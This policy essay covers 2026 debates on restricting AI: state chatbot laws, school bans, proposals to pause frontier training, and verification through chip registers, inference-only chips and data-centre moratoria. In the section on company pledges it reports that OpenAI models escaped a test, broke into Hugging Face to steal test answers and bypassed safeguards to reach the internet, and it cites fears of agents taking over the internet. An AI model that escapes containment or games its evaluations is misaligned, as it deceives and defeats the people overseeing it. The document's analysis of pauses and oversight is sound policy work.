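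When a state acts against one AI supplier, others may continue the same practice. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors. A month later, a reporter found chatbots on five other sites that gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked (White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The reporter chose or created the doctor characters, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users meet them, but it does show that the suit had not led these sites to block an obvious falsehood.

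Some states regulate chatbot conversations instead of banning them. Moen (2026), in *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey on an app maker's website, counts twelve laws in eleven states that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and refer users in crisis to help. Such rules can protect people who would ignore a ban, though only on services that obey them. But they let the conversations continue, which is hard to defend if the conversations are harming people.

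### What makes a refusal hold

Lee Krempel, who teaches English at a Baltimore high school, requires pen and paper for many assignments and tells pupils about research on relying too much on AI (Lora (2026), in *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools*). The rule needs little enforcement when pupils write in front of a teacher. The method suits short pieces better than long research projects, and some disabled pupils need a keyboard.

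Teachers who can't see the work being done often use software that estimates whether AI wrote it. The more pupils obey a ban on AI, the less teachers should trust the software's flags. Suppose pupils hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200, and the software flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 160 essays correctly and 40 wrongly. If the ban cuts the number of AI-written essays to 50, the software flags 40 correctly and about 48 wrongly.

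Schools also lose goodwill they need when they wrongly accuse pupils. In *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026), a New York pupil says a teacher accused her of using AI on an essay. Her father cleared her by showing the teacher the history of her work in Google Docs. A school that asked for this history with every essay would rely less on guesswork, although a determined pupil could still retype a chatbot's answer.

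People also need a workable way to do without the tool. Another pupil described health lessons in which the captions on AI-made slides were "genuine gibberish". A teacher who relies on such slides may be short of preparation time, and a rule against them would not provide more. A shared library of good slides would probably help more than a rule.

People's agreement with a rule restricting AI matters most where nobody checks whether they follow it. After one New York school put up a large AI-generated picture of its hawk mascot, a pupil pinned a note under it for objectors to sign, and the picture eventually came down. No rule required its removal, since staff may still use AI. But another pupil thought her classmates were about evenly split between those who worry about AI and those who are glad it spares them work, and the second group will not limit its own use.

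The wording of a refusal can put off people who would otherwise support it. One researcher, in *AI Technologies in Academia*, describes wanting to sign the Dutch open letter but repeatedly getting stuck on its first paragraphs. New York's rule has the opposite problem. It is too narrow for some of its strongest supporters, who call it a double standard that teachers can use AI when pupils can't. Extending the moratorium to lesson planning would answer that complaint, but it would also take a time-saving tool from the teachers and principals the mayor is relying on to carry out the rest of the policy.

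## Pausing frontier development: proposals, voluntary steps and objections

New York's schools could refuse every chatbot on the market without slowing the development of new ones. Since 2023 campaigners have asked governments to stop the training of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to agree that this work should at least slow down. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model from November to January 2027. Its chief executive still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

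### Four calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety rules, and governments to step in if the companies refused to pause. In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement against superintelligence, AI that would far outperform everyone at nearly all mental tasks. The statement called for a ban on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

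In September 2026, more than 60 organisations and experts backed a broader call, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. In the text, reprinted in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), they ask AI companies to stop selling and deploying frontier models as well as developing them, and investors to stop funding them.

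Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency is running. Individuals who broke either rule could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

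| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passage of time |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No set time | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Civil society call, September 2026 | Developing, deploying and selling frontier models | No set time | Five conditions, mostly new laws and regulators |
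| Sanders–Casar pause, September 2026 | Advanced AI development | No set time | A federal agency with rules and a process for reviewing models |
| Sanders–Casar ban, September 2026 | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanently | Nothing, unless Congress repeals it |

The bill's definition of superintelligence is much wider than the 2025 statement's. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the definition includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first may cover models that people already use. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it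 might qualify as artificial general intelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

The sponsors probably mean something narrower, since their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes systems that "surpass" human intelligence. The difference matters because the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. The sponsors announced the bill without releasing its full text, so the definition may have been unfinished.

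No company could end either of the September pauses on its own. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last longer if Congress were slow to fund the agency, although developers would have a strong reason to help set the agency up. The civil society call requires independent testing against internationally agreed standards, disclosure of safety spending and failed tests, and criminal liability for executives whose companies neglect human rights or the environment. It also requires strict controls in sectors such as health and finance, and a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control. Governments would need years to do all this, and a single government that objected to the international standards could hold up the rest.

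### What followed the 2023 letter

No leading developer paused. Seven weeks after the letter, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July. The signatories had no power over any developer, and they had not set a compute threshold or any other measure of which models were too powerful.

Several companies later promised to stop under certain conditions. Sanders's office quotes a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards, and similar promises that OpenAI and Meta made in 2025. Each company decides for itself whether those conditions have been met.

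In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Some outside experts thought this might have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not confirm that the incident had crossed the threshold, but said it had shut down the more capable model, an unreleased prototype.

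### Companies begin to slow down

Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause but did not want a pause.

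Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), giving two reasons to slow down immediately. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which made him fear that a similar group of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

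Dario Amodei's essay proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

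Anthropic's own delay, announced on 30 November, will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei is not satisfied with the company's safety progress by January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Constantin also reports that the company has repaired over 18,000 internal security flaws, though that number means little unless we know how serious the flaws were.

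A six-week delay offsets only part of Anthropic's recent speed-up. METR, the nonprofit that supplies Anthropic's evaluators, estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, 46 weeks of work achieve as much as 92 weeks did before. Even if Anthropic made no progress during the delay, it would still advance about 77 per cent further in a year than it used to.

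### Delaying training is not withdrawing a product

Anthropic's pauses left existing models in service. The company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, which customers will notice only if it delays the next model's release. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that block misuse. The export controls of June 2026, by contrast, took two models from all their users within hours.

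A delay in training is therefore much easier to impose than a stop on a product, because no one is using the model yet. But a delay does nothing about harm from current models, which is much of what worries the organisations behind the September call. They name fraud, surveillance, weapons and the loss of entry-level jobs. Their demand that companies stop deploying frontier models would address those harms, but it would face all the difficulties of stopping a tool in daily use.

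Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, 60 to 90 days at first (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, the waits would give humanity 84 extra days. That is right on his assumptions, but a waiting period is mainly useful for capping the speed of self-improvement. If each generation has to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait allows six and a 90-day wait allows four. At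 the current pace a 14-day wait hardly matters, and even in a runaway it would permit far more generations than people could study. The cap is also incomplete, because older models can continue the research during the wait, and Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

Amodei's objection to pausing is only partial, because he also wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security catch up. For a model that crossed a threshold, that would be a moratorium with a condition for lifting it.

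### Doubts about the companies' motives

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies, or an election stunt. Both companies have since delayed training, so they have partly met his challenge. It is hard to tell from outside how much the delays hurt them. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, 11 days after it first sold shares to the public. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage, though other news may have moved the price.

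Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that all Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of its competitors. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent, because they would work beside people who earn several times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Anthropic can also withdraw the evaluators' invitation, whereas the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent have legal authority.

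METR's first findings do not settle the charge of regulatory capture, because a report that Anthropic is speeding up might alarm a regulator but might equally please a shareholder. Amodei's views on legislation are better evidence against the charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

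### Why each company waits for the others

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals will use it to catch up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that developers need a lead to take burdensome precautions, and that if the leaders stopped, others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Company heads make a milder version of this argument when they support slowing down together but not alone. Amodei would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days if a law also bound his competitors, but chose 14 days when acting alone.

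This is a coordination problem. In a small example, two companies each decide whether to pause. The first number in each cell is the value of the result to company A, and the second is the value to company B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies like a joint pause best. A should pause if it expects B to pause, because it then gets 4 instead of 3, and continue if it expects B to continue, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. Two companies that would both rather pause can therefore keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop. With these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause.

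More rivals make a pause harder to achieve. Suppose the pause fails if any one company continues, and each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of pausing. With three rivals, the chance that all of them pause is 51 per cent, which is barely enough. A fourth rival, perhaps in China, lowers the chance to 41 per cent.

The example assumes that company heads mean what they say. If being the only one to continue is worth 5 instead of 3, each company does better by continuing whatever the other does, and a promise to pause if others do is worthless without a penalty. An expected penalty above 1 would then make pausing the better choice for both. Company heads can just as easily give a speech in favour of slowing down together in either situation, so outsiders cannot tell from it which situation applies. A law with penalties works in both, if inspectors can detect cheating. A private agreement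 might be illegal, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Amodei has asked for a waiver.

### Stopping first

The blogger Scott Alexander started a long argument in the autumn of 2026 by attacking a strategy he called SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He would prefer a pause that everyone joins, including governments, or failing that, one among the most safety-minded companies, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). If both fail, he would like those companies to stay ahead and use their lead for safety.

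Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, answers that racing to gain time for safety is still racing, and that people with much worse intentions have the same plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone. Häggström thinks a company in that position should stop whether or not others follow. These are reasons of conscience, like those of academics who refuse to use AI, and they don't depend on what a rival does. They therefore don't answer Decker's objection, which is about consequences.

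*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that a company could stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and start again if nobody followed. In the two-company example, suppose that both would otherwise continue, and that A stops for a tenth of the period to see what B does. A ends up with 3.7 if B joins and 1.9 if it doesn't, compared with 2 if A never stops. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the chance that B will join is more than about 6 per cent. If A can't recover the lost ground, and racing is then worth only 1.5 to it, the chance has to be above 24 per cent.

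The risk is modest in both cases, which is a good argument against treating a unilateral pause as surrender. Irving concedes that the plan would require difficult judgement from a company, which would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped. Anthropic's delay could have tested the idea, but Amodei did not make its length depend on what others do. The day before he announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models.

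### The lead over China

Amodei thinks a pause confined to American companies can last only as long as their lead over China, because Chinese developers would overtake them after that. He says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a 12-month lead and nearly a quarter of a 6-month one. By this reasoning, the United States could pause for the six months proposed in the 2023 letter, but not for the years that the September proposals might take.

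The limit is somewhat flexible. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States can slow China in other ways, above all by restricting its access to chips. Chinese developers also gain less from an American pause if they have been learning from American models, since they would have nothing new to copy. But these factors only extend the time available, and a pause of several years would need China's consent. In September, Berkowitz saw no similar change of attitude there. Later that month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could build trust but does not commit either side to slowing down.

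### A jump when the pause ends

Chip factories would keep running during a pause in training, so the computing power available to developers would keep growing. Suppose the amount available for one training run doubles every year, and governments suspend training for two years. The first model after the pause could then use four times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level by then, after training an intermediate model. The pause therefore removes a step at which people might have noticed a problem, though it does not make AI more powerful than it would have been. Rivals that had caught up during the pause would also all start training at once.

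The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. On the same assumption, six months adds 41 per cent to the computing power available and six weeks adds 8 per cent, so the objection has little force against Anthropic's delay. The jump also depends on whether companies keep buying chips. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against a pause because it predicts that one would scare off investors and leave AI stagnant for years. If the prediction is right, much less computing power would build up during the pause.

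A pause that stops only training is the most likely to produce a jump, because companies would keep earning money from existing models and buying chips to run them. Governments could make the jump smaller by also limiting new chips and data centres, or by lifting the pause in steps. In the example, they could allow the first new model twice the old computing power and require tests before anyone used four times as much.

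Another objection is that a pause could lead to lasting stagnation. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it very unlikely that people would stop AI development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because they would not forget something so valuable. Nuclear power is a partial counterexample, since many countries remembered it and still built few reactors for decades. But Grace's argument is stronger for a pause on training than for most moratoria, because people would still be using AI every day and could easily imagine wanting a better version.

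### Whether safety research needs newer models

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act on their own or deceive people in any serious way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for researchers and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

If he is right, the objection is now largely an argument for pausing training, because researchers would still have plenty to study. It could become an objection again if researchers had learned all they could from today's models and the worst failures appeared only in stronger ones. Nobody can know in advance when that would happen, so the authority would need to check during the pause whether the research was still producing results.

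The objection applies more strongly to the September call, because the call would stop both development and deployment. Independent assessors are supposed to certify advanced models before release, but developers could not finish a new model for them to assess. Brazil's courts created the same problem for GM soy. An exemption for supervised research would solve the problem.

### Who would hold the power

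A government that can stop frontier training can also decide who may resume it. The Sanders–Casar agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, have dangerous capabilities removed and supervise the destruction of forbidden systems. Those who resisted would face prison. A president could use such an agency to reward friendly companies. Similarly, if an antitrust waiver let companies agree on how fast to improve their products, they might also find ways to keep competitors out. Even a pause that treats all developers alike would favour those that already sell the best models, since nobody else could train a better one.

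Supporters of a pause reply that power is already concentrated. The September call objects that a handful of private companies decide how much danger the public should accept. Buterin has a similar worry about the plan to let the most careful companies win, because it relies on a few people staying trustworthy once they have a decisive lead. An agency at least answers to elected politicians and, in principle, to the courts.

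That defence depends on details the sponsors have not given. Their summary provides for a board of experts that would only advise. The summary does not mention a deadline for the agency's decisions, or any right of appeal for a developer whose model the agency wants to destroy.

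## Checking a frontier pause through chips and data centres

The heads of the leading AI companies say they could slow down further if a law also bound their competitors. Such a law would need inspectors who can tell whether a competitor has stopped. Most detailed proposals for an enforceable pause begin with hardware, because inspectors can count chips but cannot search every computer for a new algorithm.

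### Why proposals start with chips

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Buying that many unnoticed is hard because few companies supply them. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate their stages of production, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that a new factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and needs expertise that is hard to copy. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026), in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, also rely on these bottlenecks to make a pause workable.

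Some evidence suggests that a shortage of chips slows developers. In November 2026 the Chinese company Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business. An analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed American export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). But export controls only have to slow a rival, whereas under a pause each side also has to be convinced that the other has stopped.

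### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose staff expect that building superintelligence with present methods would end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty between the United States and China that other countries could join. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

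| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. GPT-4 was the first of about 30 models estimated by 2025 to have passed 10²⁵ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). So a developer could not legally repeat a training run from 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set such a limit, and the two most lenient allow a thousand times as much computation as MIRI's.

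To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to find and register every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each chip's location and serial number, and governments would update it every 90 days. They would need approval before anyone moved a chip, and a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

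Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors inside. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a monitored site and use it remotely. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an unregistered cluster below the limit could not quickly break the main prohibition.

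The treaty also restricts research, because a better training method can make up for missing chips. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading one training run over many sites, and faster AI chips. Work on narrow tools, such as those for medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would check compliance through interviews, informants and their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. That may be so for human researchers, but monitoring them would be less effective if AI systems do much of the research, as Amodei says they have begun to do.

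A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites would need its approval, so it seems either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would therefore still depend on its own satellites and spies. Penalties would start with sanctions and could extend, as a last resort, to cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility developing superintelligence. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice.

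The pause could last for decades. The suggested conditions for lifting it include a field of safety research with years of success, broad agreement that its methods work, and strong controls against misuse. No single company could meet these conditions. People could keep using existing models throughout the pause, so the treaty would disrupt current use far less than the civil society call of September 2026.

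### How a government could lose the option to pause

Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, asks in his later paper whether governments could still impose such a regime if they delayed the decision. He describes four groups of developments, 15 in all, that could prevent governments from doing so, and rates how hard each development would be to reverse.

| Group | Developments | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
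| Control of hardware | Existing or new chips become impossible to track | Difficult to reverse |
| | Owners defeat the monitoring | Reversible |
| Training limits | Better algorithms or a new kind of AI need far less computation | Almost impossible to reverse |
| | Training spreads over many small sites, or research limits fail | Difficult to reverse |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains or releases one, including one that can run without human help | Almost impossible to reverse |
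| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or world politics changes | Difficult to reverse |
| | Companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, or threats of punishment are not credible | Reversible |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, but the pattern is plausible. A government can reverse its refusal to admit inspectors, but it cannot make a published algorithm secret again. Governments might therefore agree to a pause only after they have lost the technical means to enforce it.

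Barnett recommends that governments prepare for a pause now, without yet starting one. They should find out where chips are, keep chipmaking equipment in few countries, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. New chips should also report their location. The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would move in this direction by letting the Commerce Department monitor chips after export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

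Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about waiting supports such preparation if it is cheap, because preparing keeps a choice open while governments learn more. But Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He concludes that governments should act early, but the same argument would have been as good five years ago and will be as good five years from now if nothing has gone wrong. His argument is a better reason for keeping a register of chips than for an immediate halt.

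### A limit that has to keep falling

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A limit on computation has to fall at the same rate to keep catching a given dangerous ability. After two years, it would have to be one-ninth of its original level at the slowest rate and 1/3,600 at the fastest.

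| Yearly fall | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time on 16 H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |

These times assume that the chips run at full speed, so real runs would take longer. The register would still have to cover much smaller clusters. In the sixtyfold case, a single H100 could do the work in just over three days, so inspectors would have to look for individual chips. In that case, the requirement would also drop below 10²² operations, where the draft treaty requires no approval, in less than 14 months, compared with just over four years at threefold a year.

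The gap between the two estimates therefore matters more than the exact limit in the treaty. At the lower rate, governments would have several years to adjust the limit. At the higher rate, a pause based on chips alone would fail almost immediately, which is why the draft also restricts research. Those restrictions would presumably slow the fall in the computation needed, and so would the limit on training if researchers need large experiments to find better methods. But occasional breakthroughs are much larger than the average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

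Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, because a small data centre looks much like any other building. The eight proposals they examined focus more on monitoring known chips.

### Why a finished model is harder to contain

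A few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. If the model itself is dangerous, authorities would have to watch even small clusters and control what people do on them. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that MacBooks, which no export control restricts, can already run many advanced and potentially dangerous models.

Deleting the model would not be enough, because a developer cannot prove to a rival government that no copy remains. Even the largest open-weight models fit on an ordinary hard drive, and training produces many copies because developers spread the model over many chips and save it repeatedly. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He therefore wants governments to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, while training still requires a building full of chips.

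Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help to develop a catastrophically harmful successor. The treaty lets people go on using existing models because it treats them as safe, an assumption that was easier to defend in 2025. If Amodei is right that companies now use AI to build much better AI, some models already in service may meet that definition. Governments would then have to monitor how people use them, which would be far more intrusive than the published plan and much more disruptive to customers.

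### The hardwired pause

Krueger and 26 other researchers proposed a different design in 2026, which they call a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run finished models that had been approved. A thief or smuggler could not use these chips to train a model. Governments would also replace the chips already in use.

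Inference-only chips would remove much of the need to monitor what people run. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors have to determine whether a general-purpose chip is training a model or answering a customer's question. With inference-only chips, they would mainly have to check that the building contained no other kind.

Parts of the idea already exist. The Next Platform (2026) reports that the start-up Taalas builds chips with one AI model fixed in their circuits, and that it had spent only $30 million on development before launching them. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a similar processor designed by Chinese researchers. Both projects aim at efficient computing, so they show that such chips are possible, but not that the chips would withstand a government determined to misuse them.

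A model built into a chip's circuits is also hard to correct. When researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter and restored the service within three weeks. If the fault had been in a hardwired model, a complete repair might have required new chips, though a filter running on other hardware could still have helped.

Krueger says inference-only chips cannot be used to advance the frontier. They cannot train the next model, but an approved model running on them could still help someone write a better training program to run on hidden chips. The plan would therefore work best if the approved models were poor at AI research, which might rule out some of the best models now in use.

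Another approach would keep chips flexible but make them stop working without current permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that each future chip contain thousands of small security blocks that each check for an up-to-date authorisation. Such a chip could run new models after a pause, whereas a hardwired one would be obsolete. But whoever issued the authorisations could disable a hospital's chips as easily as those used for a training run. Neither approach would control chips already in use, which would have to be replaced. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years just to develop secure controls on chips, so a pause that began sooner would have to rely on inspectors.

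### Could governments find 99.9 per cent of chips?

Krueger estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Public researchers have found far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent.

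Those figures do not refute the estimate, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public information, while a government could demand sales records, question suppliers and punish owners who did not register. Reaching 99.9 per cent would still require nearly every government with many chips to cooperate, including about its military sites. It would also require nearly complete sales records and very little chip smuggling. Koopmanschap and Barten think hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no publicly known owner.

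Even if the estimate is right, the missing 0.1 per cent of 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000, which is within Barnett's range for training a frontier model. If governments found 99 per cent instead, about 200,000 would be missing. The risk depends more on who holds the missing chips than on the percentage found. One government with all 20,000 could do a great deal with them, while thousands of small owners with a few each could do little.

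The number of hidden chips would at least stop growing if governments controlled production. Chips also wear out and fall behind newer ones. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given task by two-thirds each year, 20,000 old chips could do two years from now what 180,000 can do today.

### Stopping data centres instead

Many American politicians favour limiting hardware more crudely, by stopping the construction of data centres. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium. By then more than 100 local communities had adopted their own moratoria and 12 states were considering one, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office.

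A US Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers any data centre that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very high-power server racks, whatever its owner uses it for. This second test makes it harder to disguise an AI data centre as something else, but it could also stop a new supercomputer for weather forecasting.

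Under the bill, existing data centres could keep running, but companies could not upgrade them, and builders would have to stop work on unfinished ones. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, which leaves a large loophole if courts decide that replacing old chips with faster ones counts as maintenance. A company could also switch chips from serving customers to training. The moratorium might then make chatbots slower or more expensive without delaying the next frontier model.

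To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws requiring federal approval of AI products, protecting jobs and sharing the industry's wealth. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and give local people the power to reject them. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. Most of these conditions have nothing to do with whether frontier training is safe, so the moratorium could continue long after researchers had solved the safety problem, or end before they had.

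According to Krueger, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in the November 2026 elections. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on construction. Krueger concludes that voters want a pause on AI itself. He also cites polls on that question. The polls are better evidence than the ballot measures, because a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about superintelligence would vote the same way on a data centre.

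A local moratorium can give residents everything they wanted without slowing AI. If a county refuses a data centre and the company builds an identical one in the next county, the first county avoids the noise and the demand for water, but the company still gets the same computing capacity, though it may lose some months finding land and a power connection. Local refusals would reduce total capacity only if so many places refused that companies ran out of good sites.

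A national moratorium stops companies from avoiding it by moving between states, but gives them a reason to build abroad. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Since the American laws would have to cover areas from product approval to union jobs, few countries could qualify soon. The ban would apply to allies as well as rivals, giving both a stronger reason to develop their own chips.

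Krueger supports a pause but thinks a moratorium on new data centres is not enough, because it doesn't affect existing chips. Such a moratorium is still much simpler to enforce than his own plan, because a county can see whether someone is building a data centre and can stop construction without a foreign government's consent.

### Cost, secrecy and consent

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and would mean giving up some benefits of better AI and the American lead. Continuing to use existing models would reduce the loss, but investors have paid for many data centres expecting more capable models. Some universities would also have to hand over their clusters, since 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

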